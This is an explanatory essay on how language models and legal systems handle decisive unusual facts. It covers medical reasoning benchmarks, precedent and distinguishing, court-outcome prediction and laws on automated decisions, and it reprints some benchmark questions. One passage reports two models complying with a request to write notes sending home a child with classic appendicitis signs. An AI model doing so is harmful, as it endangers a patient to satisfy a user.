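The medical abstraction and reasoning corpus, or mARC, is a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that researchers wrote to provoke the Einstellung effect. Each question describes a patient who seems to call for a stock response, but includes a fact that makes this response wrong. The questions require only knowledge that a new medical graduate should have. In 53 of them, one option is to seek more information.

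Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. A lethargic 40-year-old on life support takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. He has a new condition called "Nobrain syndrome", in which the whole brain is missing. A recording of his brain activity lacks the usual rhythm. The doctor can order a CT scan to look for bleeding in the brain, order an MRI to look for a stroke, repeat the recording, reverse the warfarin with plasma and vitamin K, or get more of his history.

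A later paper on the same questions, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, sets out the logic. Let $C$ be the cue, that the patient takes a drug that reduces clotting. Let $H$ be the stock hypothesis, that his brain is bleeding, and let $B$ be the blocking fact, that he has no brain. Background knowledge $K$ includes the rule that a bleed in the brain requires a brain. Doctors learn to go from $C$ to $H$ by habit, and the habit is usually sensible. In this case, though,

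$$K\cup\{B\}\vdash\neg H,$$

which means that the background knowledge and the blocking fact together prove that $H$ is false. A scan for bleeding is pointless and the lethargy needs another explanation, so the correct answer is to find out more.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the plasma and vitamin K, explaining that the lethargy and the abnormal recording suggested a possible bleed inside the skull. The syndrome is invented, so no model can have seen a labelled case of it, but the definition in the question is enough to rule out the bleed.

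Another question involves a boy who was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. He arrives with broken legs and an alarmingly low blood pressure reading from the right arm. OpenAI's o1 identified the decisive fact, that the reading was unreliable, but still followed the usual routine of repeating a doubtful measurement. It recommended using a cuff on his forehead, which is impossible. The correct answer was to start intravenous fluids.

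In this first round, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 did best, scoring 50 and 48 per cent. Several other models scored below 20 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Five physicians averaged 66 per cent. The models also tended to be overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated a question with a slightly different patient age.

Shidara and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in January 2026. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75 per cent, and neither it nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning differed significantly from the physicians. All four are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Models without this training still did poorly. GPT-5.1 also rejected the forehead cuff.

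The researchers then looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had got wrong. Physicians averaged 36 per cent on these. The researchers ran each model 15 times on every question. They counted a model as confidently correct on a question if a statistical interval for its success rate lay entirely above one half, which takes at least 11 correct runs. Claude 4.1 Opus was confidently correct on 11 of the 20 questions, confidently wrong on five and in between on four. The five models that did best on these questions were each confidently correct on 11 to 14 of them.

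This comparison is unfair to the physicians because the questions were chosen from those they had answered incorrectly. Choosing twenty questions that Claude had answered incorrectly would have made the physicians look better. A fairer test would use one group of physicians to choose the questions and a different group to answer them. The result does show that the models and the physicians make different mistakes, so each could sometimes correct the other.

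The overall scores also need caution. Only five physicians answered the questions, so the 95 per cent interval for their average is wide, from 55 to 75 per cent. Claude's interval is much narrower, from 74 to 76, but it appears to cover only variation between runs on the same questions, and the score could easily differ by eight points on a new set of 100 questions. Kim and colleagues also published the questions online, so the training data of later models may include them. That could explain part of the improvement, though probably not why reasoning models did so much better than other models of a similar age.

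### Pairs of patients who differ in one fact

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same effect with 5,383 pairs of cases drawn from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients with 49 possible diseases. A language model rewrote each chosen patient's data as a short first-person account. To make the second case in each pair, it replaced the fact that best distinguished the correct diagnosis from its closest competitor with a fact that pointed to the competitor.

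In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. A relative once had a collapsed lung. In the original case, the man has had one too, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The edited case replaces only his earlier collapsed lung, with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct diagnosis is then a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

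The main measure is the bias trap rate. It counts only the pairs in which a model diagnosed the original case correctly, and gives the share of these in which the model repeated the old diagnosis after the edit:

$$R_{\text{bias}}=\frac{\text{original correct, old diagnosis repeated after the edit}}{\text{original correct}}.$$

Including only the originals that a model answered correctly is meant to separate the Einstellung effect from ignorance of the disease. The table shows the results for several models. Its last two columns were calculated from the paper's figures by division and subtraction.

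| Model | Original case correct | Then repeated the old diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Then switched correctly | Then gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

GPT-5 diagnosed about 2,920 of the original patients correctly. After the edit, it repeated the old diagnosis for about 1,520 of them and switched to the correct new one for about 850. Choosing at random between the old and new diagnoses would have been correct half the time, although that requires already knowing the two options.

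The last two columns show that GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both switched correctly 29 per cent of the time. The trap rates differ because Claude, when it failed, was more likely to name a third disease. These results cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more susceptible because they have learned the usual patterns more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness.

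The researchers had GPT-5 sort its own errors by what it had written before answering, and experts checked a sample. In 35 per cent of the errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive fact, which the researchers call blindness. In 43 per cent, it mentioned the fact but didn't analyse it enough to change the diagnosis. In the other 22 per cent, it explained the fact away, for example by inventing a mechanism that made it fit the old diagnosis. The paper's wording suggests that the last two figures are shares of the cases where GPT-5 mentioned the fact, but the three figures add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all the errors. The sorting relies on written reasoning, which is an incomplete record of what influenced a model's answer.

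The researchers built a system to reduce these errors. It lists the patient's findings before considering a diagnosis, looks up evidence for and against each candidate, and deducts points when a finding the disease should produce is missing. It runs on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and learned from 853 training cases. The share of pairs in which it diagnosed both patients correctly rose from 12 to 24 per cent. Most of that gain came from diagnosing more of the original patients correctly. Among pairs where the original patient was diagnosed correctly, the share in which the system then switched to the correct diagnosis for the other patient rose only from 29 to 35 per cent.

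### How good are the pairs?

Chen and colleagues report no score for physicians who took the test as the models did, so we don't know whether the 52 per cent trap rate is worse than human performance. It would be alarming if a competent doctor would nearly always switch. Four physicians did check a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1 per cent of them valid, which is good evidence that most of the edits make medical sense. But agreeing that an edited case fits a given diagnosis is easier than arriving at that diagnosis without help.

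In the pair with the collapsed lung, the system's explanation for changing the diagnosis includes the false claim that a past clot rules out a collapsed lung. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but a patient who has had a clot can still have a collapsed lung. Suppose that among real patients who share all the other facts, a collapsed lung is four times as common as an embolism, and that a past clot is six times as common in the embolism group. For patients with a past clot, the odds are then six to four in favour of an embolism. An embolism is the best single guess, but 40 per cent of these patients would have a collapsed lung, so a doctor would order a scan before deciding.

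The researchers kept only patients for whom DDXPlus gave the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor almost the same probability, within half a percentage point, because they wanted cases that nobody could solve from overall probabilities. This choice also makes the results harder to interpret. Even an ideal forecaster with only those probabilities will often choose the wrong diagnosis when two are nearly tied, which may partly explain why GPT-5 got just 54 per cent of the original cases right. The near-tie is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the familiar pattern strongly favours the original diagnosis. However, a detail that points to the competitor should be enough to break a tie, so if the DDXPlus probabilities are realistic, repeating the old diagnosis is a clearer mistake than it would otherwise be.

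The patients in DDXPlus are computer-generated, so they may not be realistic. A language model that has learned about real emergency patients might reasonably estimate a different rate of embolism among 22-year-olds from the one in the dataset.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the edited cases, and the researchers kept a pair if at least two of the three models agreed that the edit pointed to the new diagnosis. All three were also among the models tested, which could have favoured them because the test leaves out edits they rejected as unconvincing. This makes their high trap rates more striking. Models accepted edits when shown the new diagnosis, but often failed to act on them when they had to find the diagnosis themselves.

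Language models are not very reliable at writing such edits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models had to make the smallest change to a case that would change the clinical answer, and few of their changes were valid. Of 672 failed attempts, 57 per cent were medically reasonable changes that left the answer the same, and another 26 per cent changed more than necessary. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of invalid edits by taking the new facts from the disease descriptions in DDXPlus and by having physicians check a sample.

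### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as the physicians on mARC but repeated the old diagnosis in 61 per cent of the MedEinst pairs that counted. Because the same model took both tests, the difference in results must come mainly from the questions and the scoring.

The missing brain in the mARC question makes a brain bleed impossible, and it is so strange that it is hard to overlook. The old blood clot in the MedEinst case only changes the odds between two diagnoses, and it is one line in an ordinary list of symptoms and past illnesses. More than half of the mARC questions also let the test-taker ask for more information, as a careful doctor often would, while MedEinst accepts only the competing diagnosis.

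The scores also measure different things. A mARC score of 75 per cent is a share of all questions, and it seems good because physicians averaged 66 per cent. The bias trap rate covers only patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly, and it has no human figure to compare it with. Physicians might have a high trap rate too, since they also expect common diseases.

A third test suggests that the weakness also appears when the detail is decisive and doesn't depend on synthetic probabilities. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 467 questions from published medication-safety rules for *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, and experts checked every question. The rules have conditions. For example, a guideline may advise against a drug only for older people, so changing only the patient's age can reverse the correct answer.

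Across 28 models, average accuracy fell from 63.6 per cent on ordinary questions to 45.1 per cent on questions built around such a change. Differences between the two sets of questions may explain some of the drop. A stricter measure uses 89 linked pairs and counts a pair only if a model answers both questions correctly. On this measure, the average was 20 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 38 per cent.

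Most of the larger models were better at adding a warning than at withdrawing one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct on 62 per cent of the questions where the changed fact made a rule apply, but on only 35 per cent of those where it made the rule stop applying. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with 75 per cent on the first kind of question and 78 per cent on the second. Models often mentioned the changed fact in their explanations but still gave the old warning, as o1 had done with the boy's arm.

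This imbalance matters for people whose unusual fact counts in their favour, such as the loan applicant whose income was low until a solvent firm hired her. A language model that behaved as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with medicines might mention her new job and still advise refusing the loan. This is only an analogy, because lending differs from medicine, where a needless warning about a drug usually does less harm than a missed one.

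### When the expected answer is missing

Researchers can also test for reliance on familiar patterns by keeping the description of the patient the same and changing the answer options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them.

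All six models did worse on the altered questions. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. The other three models gave 18, 23 and 25 fewer correct answers, but the article's text and table differ on which model had which drop.

Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model which truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. Someone who has to choose the best of five options can compare them, but choosing "none of the other answers" requires being sure that every other option is wrong. Exam questions about the best next step often include a second-best step that a doctor could defend. Human test-takers might also score lower on the altered version, but the study didn't test any. Still, difficulty alone can't easily explain the lower scores of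 the four other models, because DeepSeek-R1 lost only six answers on the same questions.

Newer models still have this problem. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 495 exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. GPT-5.4 still chose a wrong option for 64 per cent of the altered questions from one exam set and 68 per cent from another, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 81 and 82 per cent. Instructions to be cautious reduced the average rate of wrong choices across the five models from about 70 to 48 per cent.

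Their study also used open questions from patients who had left out something important. When the complaint seemed harmless, the models gave specific advice without the missing information in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. When the symptoms sounded urgent, they did so in only 5 to 36 per cent. So a decisive fact that nobody has mentioned seems least likely to emerge when the rest of the case looks ordinary, as the woman's loan application does.

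Language models scored those open answers, which may affect the figures. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that a model's apparent safety changes when the judge is a model from the same company or a human. The multiple-choice results, which don't depend on a judge, support the same conclusion.

Language models can also follow a user's instructions despite a decisive fact. In one case that Handler and colleagues describe, a five-year-old has fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and other classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes that send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

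### Accepting a new fact too readily

In all these tests the model gives too little weight to a fact in front of it. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found the opposite error, giving too much weight to a new fact, in a test they call MedCounterFact. They began with 203 questions on whether one treatment works better than another, and reports of the clinical trials that answer them. They then replaced the name of the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. In one altered trial, heroin appears to improve patients' health.

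The nine models generally gave the same answers as they had for the real treatments, even though they could choose "uncertain". They chose it more often without the altered trials, so they could sometimes recognise a treatment as implausible, but the trials overrode this. Even when the researchers told the models to be sceptical, replacing the treatment raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. For the poisons, up to 80 per cent of the written explanations gave no indication of a problem. One model, given a SIM card as a surgical treatment, suggested that it might be a flat, absorbable material.

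Mo and colleagues also examined the internal state of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier to tell from that state whether a word stood for a medical treatment or an everyday object, then applied it to the word "toaster" as the model processed an altered trial. The classifier identified the toaster as an object at the first mention, but after about six mentions it consistently classified it as a treatment. This complete shift did not happen when the word appeared in randomly chosen trial sentences instead.

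Many of these answers are defensible. A typical question begins "Given these studies", and a student given a fictional study in an exam would also report its findings. Models should follow the evidence about the invented words, because the name of a new drug also looks like an invented word. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should usually rely on the material they are given, and don't claim to know when they shouldn't. The nine models they tested included the smaller GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the strongest models from OpenAI or Google at the time.

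The two kinds of test can reward opposite behaviour. Nobody could live to 40 without a brain, so a model that rejected Nobrain syndrome as impossible would show the scepticism that Mo and colleagues were looking for. On mARC, the same scepticism would earn a point only if it led the model to request more history.

The more likely a surprising detail is to be true, the more it should change a decision. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 has a failing employer and a file that says "employer in liquidation", and clerks mistakenly add the same note to the files of one in 1,000 of the others. About half of the notes are then false. If the risk of default is 90 per cent with a failing employer and 10 per cent without, the best estimate for an applicant with the note is 50 per cent. A model that ignored the note would predict about 10 per cent, and one that treated it as certainly true would predict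 90. The lender could avoid both errors by phoning the employer to check the note.

Free text makes this problem worse because anyone who can add a sentence to the file can influence the decision. An applicant may write that a solvent firm has just hired her when none has. False claims of this kind are much harder to make in a table with three columns, but such a table also leaves out true information about an applicant's job.

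### Newer models and real patients

The models tested in mARC and MedEinst have since had several successors, which may well do better on both tests. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Its 333 cases aren't built around one decisive detail, but a model has to find the facts itself by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests.

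Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4 per cent. On average, both raised nearly 90 per cent of the topics that clinicians had marked as essential. But Claude Opus 5 met every requirement in only 29.4 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3 per cent. This is partly because the scoring is strict. A typical case has five required actions, such as ordering a particular test, and a model fails if it omits one. A model that completed each action 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete all five in 44 per cent of cases, the same rate as Claude Opus 5.

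The share of essential topics raised is more relevant to finding a decisive fact. The newest models raised nearly 90 per cent of these topics, which suggests that they usually ask the standard questions. This is weaker evidence that they would ask about unusual facts, because the topics clinicians list as essential are those they already expect to matter. The effect of conversation varied by model. GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher when it could question the patient than when it received a full summary at the start, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 34.5 points lower.

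A model can also miss a fact that is already in a patient's record. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models in electronic health record systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine when the record listed one. GPT-5.5 made fewer such mistakes, apparently because it searched the records more often. The two models seemed equally good at clinical reasoning, so a model that would have weighed a decisive fact well can still miss it by never retrieving it.

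Evidence based on real patients is mixed. Handler and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models did better than clinicians on several tasks, including diagnosis in real emergency department cases. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a comparison of 95 models on 87 tasks from real clinical data, in which even the strongest models were unreliable on work resembling everyday clinical documentation. Both kinds of study average over many patients, so neither can show how a model handles a rare case that depends on a single fact.

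## Legal reasoning: how courts treat a fact no earlier case contained

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges also decide new cases by looking at old ones. An earlier decision in a relevant case, called a precedent, can bind later courts. If a new case contains a fact that no precedent had, the court can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs from it in a way that matters legally.

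A precedent can also lose its force altogether. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A court with the power to do so may overrule the precedent, or the court that set it may have ignored a binding precedent. Distinguishing a precedent is milder, because it still governs cases like the one it decided.

### A precedent as a set of factors

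Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have made this procedure precise. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out a model that John Horty developed from earlier computer programs such as HYPO. The model describes each case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side.

Their example is a claim that a defendant misused a trade secret. Suppose that in an earlier case two factors favoured the plaintiff: the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff ($p_1$), and the plaintiff had taken security measures ($p_2$). One factor favoured the defendant, that the information was available elsewhere ($d_1$). The plaintiff won, and the judge gave the deception as the reason. In Horty's reason model, the precedent consists of the facts, the reason and the result:

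$$c=(\{p_1,p_2,d_1\},\ \{p_1\},\ \text{plaintiff}).$$

The decision implies a ranking. The judge's reason outweighed every factor on the other side, so $\{d_1\}<\{p_1\}$, and any larger set of plaintiff's factors that includes the deception outweighs $d_1$ too. A later decision respects the precedent if the two rankings don't contradict each other. If the next plaintiff was also deceived but took no security measures, a court bound by the precedent must still find for her, because the first judge treated deception as sufficient against $d_1$. (Horty's simpler result model ignores the judge's reason and credits the victory to both plaintiff's factors together, so the missing security measures would free the court.)

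Suppose a new case has the same three factors and a fourth that has never come up before, which is that the defendant could have learned the secret by taking the product apart ($d_2$). If the court finds for the defendant because of $d_2$, its decision implies $\{p_1,p_2\}<\{d_2\}$. If it finds for the plaintiff because of the deception, its decision implies $\{d_1,d_2\}<\{p_1\}$. Neither ranking contradicts the precedent, which contains no information about $d_2$, so the court is free to decide either way. But a court that finds for the defendant must rely on the new fact. If it gave $d_1$ alone as its reason, its decision would imply $\{p_1,p_2\}<\{d_1\}$, which contradicts the precedent.

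A trained classifier treats the same case differently. Suppose a logistic regression trained on past trade-secret cases weights deception at 2, security measures at 1 and availability elsewhere at −1.5. The plaintiff's log-odds of winning are 1.5, a probability of 82 per cent. Since $d_2$ was absent from every past case, a ridge penalty sets its weight to zero, and the model predicts the same 82 per cent for the new plaintiff.

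Liu and colleagues show that a set of precedents can also be written as a classifier, but one with three possible outputs: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, or the precedents allow either result. The new case gets the third output. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to learn this output from decided cases, because each of them ended with a winner.

The lawyers also know which side $d_2$ favours before any court has ruled on it. The lender used the same kind of knowledge when it assumed that liquidation never makes default less likely. Here, it means the lawyers can put the plaintiff's chance of winning between 0 and 82 per cent.

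Once the court has ruled, its decision binds the courts below. If the defendant wins because of $d_2$, those courts must also find for the next defendant whose product could be taken apart, provided the plaintiff has no factors beyond deception and security measures. By contrast, a classifier trained on 1,000 older cases would hardly change if this one were added to its training data.

The factor model is a limited guide to what courts do. It doesn't help with the first step, recognising that a fact is legally relevant, and it can make precedents too easy to escape. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that 26 factors can combine in $2^{26}$ ways, about 67 million, so a lawyer can nearly always find some difference from an earlier case. It proposes dividing a dispute into smaller issues and applying precedents to each. In its example, no issue depends on more than five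 elements, which can combine in only 32 ways, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue.

### When the next rule is a new one

A program trained on the old trade-secret cases might learn that a defendant who used deception loses. The court in the new case might instead rule that such a defendant loses unless the product could have been taken apart. Both rules fit every past case. Machine learning searches for a pattern in past decisions, whereas a judge makes a rule for the present case and later ones. The new rule should be consistent with the precedents, but it may widen or narrow an old factor, introduce a new one, or reflect a change in what society values.

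Courts also have no later event to show who was right, whereas a lender can see from a default that a loan was a mistake. A new legal rule succeeds if it survives appeal and other judges accept it, so the court has to give reasons that can persuade them. Counting the past cases that fit the rule won't persuade them, because the competing rule fits just as many.

This argument applies mainly to hard cases, because many disputes are routine and the old rule settles them. Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, separates the two kinds of law using the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's two conditions for learning. A machine must be able to detect a pattern, and circumstances must stay similar enough for the pattern to recur. Fagan therefore expects machine learning to do well in settled areas of law and badly in those that change quickly. Similarly, he argues, if the rules of the board game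 Go changed so that players could capture pieces only at the edges, a human champion would beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. He offers this as an explanation that still needs testing. The explanation also fits older systems better than language models, which can read a new rule before they have seen any case decided under it.

### Predicting judgments from earlier years

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments can be used to test how quickly patterns in past judgments go out of date. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that predicts these judgments from documents the court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before it rules.

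In an earlier experiment, members of the group trained simple models on words and short phrases from the court's published judgments. They removed the sections containing the judges' arguments and conclusions, and used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time. When the training and test cases came from the same mix of years, the models' predictions were correct 75 per cent of the time on average across nine articles of the Convention.

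The researchers then took the three articles with the most cases, which concern torture, fair trials and private life. Accuracy on these had been 77 per cent when the training and test cases came from mixed years. When they trained models only on older cases and tested them on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, and was lower for longer gaps between the two. To check whether having less training data caused the drop, they cut the mixed-year data to the same size as the data up to 2013, and accuracy hardly changed. This check doesn't cover the longest gap, from 2005 to 2016, for which they had far fewer training cases.

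The drop is good evidence that the mix of cases changes, or that the relation between the words in a case and its outcome does. It doesn't show how often a fact with no precedent was the cause, because new kinds of complaint, different countries and new drafting habits could all have the same effect.

A model could also be highly accurate without having learned the law. Models that received only the judges' surnames were right 65 per cent of the time. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined Legal-BERT, a language model given further training on legal texts. It found that the model's predictions were most affected by features that were mainly punctuation marks and function words, and it gives an example in which replacing a few characters reversed the prediction without materially changing the meaning. Tests on cases from the same source as the training data miss this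 reliance on superficial features, as they did with the image networks that relied on hair colour. Current language models are much stronger than Legal-BERT and may rely less on such clues.

The equal numbers of violations and non-violations also make these models look more useful than they might be in practice, because the court finds a violation in most of the cases it accepts. In another experiment, with a realistic mix of outcomes, models were right in 69 per cent of cases across 12 articles, compared with 87 per cent for always predicting the most common past outcome.

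### What a prediction tells the judge

Suppose a predictor of court decisions that is right 90 per cent of the time predicts that the plaintiff will win. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) argue that it would be a mistake for the judge to treat this as the normal result and depart from it only in special circumstances.

The 90 per cent figure describes all the cases in a test. To apply it to one case, the judge would have to assume that nothing else about the case is relevant, and a judge who has read the file knows much more about it than the predicted outcome. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from the top of an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. With no other information, the chance of red is 80 per cent. But if the person who filled the urn put in the red balls first, then the blue ones, and didn't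 shake it, the top ball is almost certainly blue.

The same problem arises if cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that of every 100 cases, 80 are clear and the predictor gets them all right, while 20 are hard and it gets half of them right. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but in a hard case its prediction is no better than a coin toss. The judge has to study the details to find out which kind of case she has, and Bex and Prakken conclude that she may then as well ignore the prediction. They would let her consider only a legal explanation for the prediction, which she can assess on its merits as she would a law journal article.

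The first part of this argument seems right, but it doesn't require a judge to ignore the prediction altogether. A judge could treat an unexpected prediction as a reason to reread the file. Extra knowledge also helps only people who use it well, and most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Bex and Prakken would answer that bail is a different task, and they exclude predictions of reoffending from their argument. Whether a released defendant commits a crime is a fact that judge and algorithm can both try to predict. A decision predictor predicts only what a judge will do, so a correct prediction counts as a success even if the judge's decision was legally wrong.

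In a second paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken consider a stronger objection. Suppose research showed that judges would make fewer mistakes overall if they always followed the algorithm. Bex and Prakken accept that a legal system that aimed to minimise errors would then have no principled reason not to follow it. They compare such a system to a bank, which wants to limit its losses over many loans, while each customer wants the bank to consider her own circumstances. In their view, most court procedures aim at justice in the individual case, which is closer to what the customer wants.

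The two aims are closer than this suggests, because every wrong judgment is an injustice to somebody. The disagreement is over whether a person has grounds to complain about a decision that ignored the facts of her case, even if the same method decides more cases correctly.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, which would limit when a decision-maker may harm someone based on such a rule. The right would depend on three considerations.

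Individualisation is how much of the person's situation the rule considers. A judge who learns during a hearing that a defendant supports a family can take this into account at once, whereas most trained models have a fixed list of inputs. Uncertainty is what remains unknown after individualisation. Adding inputs can increase it, because a model that compares a patient's weight in every year of life will find few past patients like her. The third consideration is harm. The more a decision could hurt the person, the more certain the decision-maker must be before making it.

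Whether a court violates this right depends on how it makes the decision, not on whether its prediction is correct. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong all of them, even those who got the sentence they deserved, because the method is unfit for the purpose. People can therefore invoke the right even when nobody can observe a mistake. A defendant who was refused bail cannot prove that he would have come to his trial, but he can show that nobody considered whether the rule suited his case.

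The legal model for the proposal is the Supreme Court's rejection of mandatory death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina*. In 1972, the Court had objected that American courts imposed death sentences arbitrarily, and some states responded by making the sentence mandatory for certain crimes. This was meant to produce consistency, but it often shifted discretion to prosecutors, who could determine the sentence through their choice of charge, and to juries, some of which refused to convict a murderer because they didn't want him executed. Two years after *Woodson*, the Court confirmed in *Lockett v. Ohio* that defendants facing execution are entitled to individual consideration, and in 2012 *Miller v. Alabama* extended this to juveniles facing life imprisonment without parole.

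These decisions suit the problem of a new fact because nobody has to list the relevant circumstances beforehand. A defendant can present a fact about his life that no court has heard before, and the court must consider it, though it may decide the fact makes no difference. But the Court tied this duty to the most severe punishments. A refused loan is much less serious than an execution, so the analogy supports a weaker duty for lenders.

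American courts have been less receptive when the rule comes from data. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing court consulted a risk score whose formula was a trade secret and gave him six years in prison and five years of supervision. He argued that the score violated his right to an individual sentence. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. But it recommended warning judges about the limitations of such scores.

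Cen and Raghavan object that checking the inputs places a heavy burden on the defendant, and that the score's accuracy is only an average. The court's answer also doesn't address unrecorded features, since Loomis could correct a wrong entry but couldn't add a fact that the formula had no entry for.

They suggest enforcing this right through a procedure based on American employment discrimination law. The person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected individualisation, uncertainty or harm. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would cost too much or harm others disproportionately, and the person could then propose a better method that avoids those problems.

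The proposal doesn't specify how to measure harm or how much certainty is enough. It also protects people only against harmful decisions. It could help the applicant who has a low recorded income but a new job at a solvent firm. But it gives the lender no reason to look for the hidden liquidation in the first woman's case, because granting her the loan doesn't obviously harm her.

### What fixed rules protect

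There are good reasons to apply a rule without exceptions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that bureaucracies arose partly because individual officials were inconsistent and arbitrary. If two people with the same record get different decisions because they saw different officials, at least one has grounds for complaint. Software that applies a fixed rule treats them alike. Inconsistency also makes it hard to plan, because people cannot know what they need to do to qualify. Discretion also leaves more room for prejudice. An official who may excuse a low income whenever an applicant seems reliable may find people like himself more reliable than others.

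The chapter also describes a case in which a fixed list failed. An official used a computer system to assess a disabled person's need for a state-provided carer. One question was about foot problems, and the official answered that there were none, because the person's foot or leg had been amputated. Anyone who understood the purpose of the question would have seen that this answer defeated it, but the system had no place to record the amputation.

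Distinguishing partly resolves this conflict. The judge must name the fact that makes the case different and explain why it matters, and anyone whose case shares that fact can then claim the same treatment. An exception for the applicant whom a solvent firm has just hired would cover everyone in her position, but an exception for someone who merely seems reliable could not become a rule, because nobody else could check whether it applied to them. The requirement to give reasons constrains judges less when many distinctions are possible, since a biased judge can usually find a respectable one. It also takes time and written reasons, which courts can provide more easily than a bank with thousands of small loans to decide.

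### Laws that require attention to the individual

Legislators have adopted parts of this approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. The applicant could therefore tell somebody about her new job. The article doesn't apply if a human already had real influence on the decision, even if that human never asked her about the job.

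The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act addresses the problem by regulating how software is designed. Developers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness and those that help courts apply the law, must design them so that a person can understand their limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much, and disregard or reverse their output. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The power to override a system will help only if people use it better than most of the bail judges did.

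The American rule is narrower. Since 2024, private insurers in Medicare Advantage have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare says an insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, as nH Predict does, but may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition, which gives staff a chance to notice that she is still in severe pain or cannot yet dress herself.

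## Detection: whether a system can notice that a case is new

Medicare's private insurers must reassess a patient before they stop paying for her care, but a bank with thousands of small loans cannot examine every applicant so closely. Software that cannot weigh an unusual fact would still help if it could flag the applications a loan officer should read. Researchers call recognising that an input did not come from the training distribution "out-of-distribution detection".

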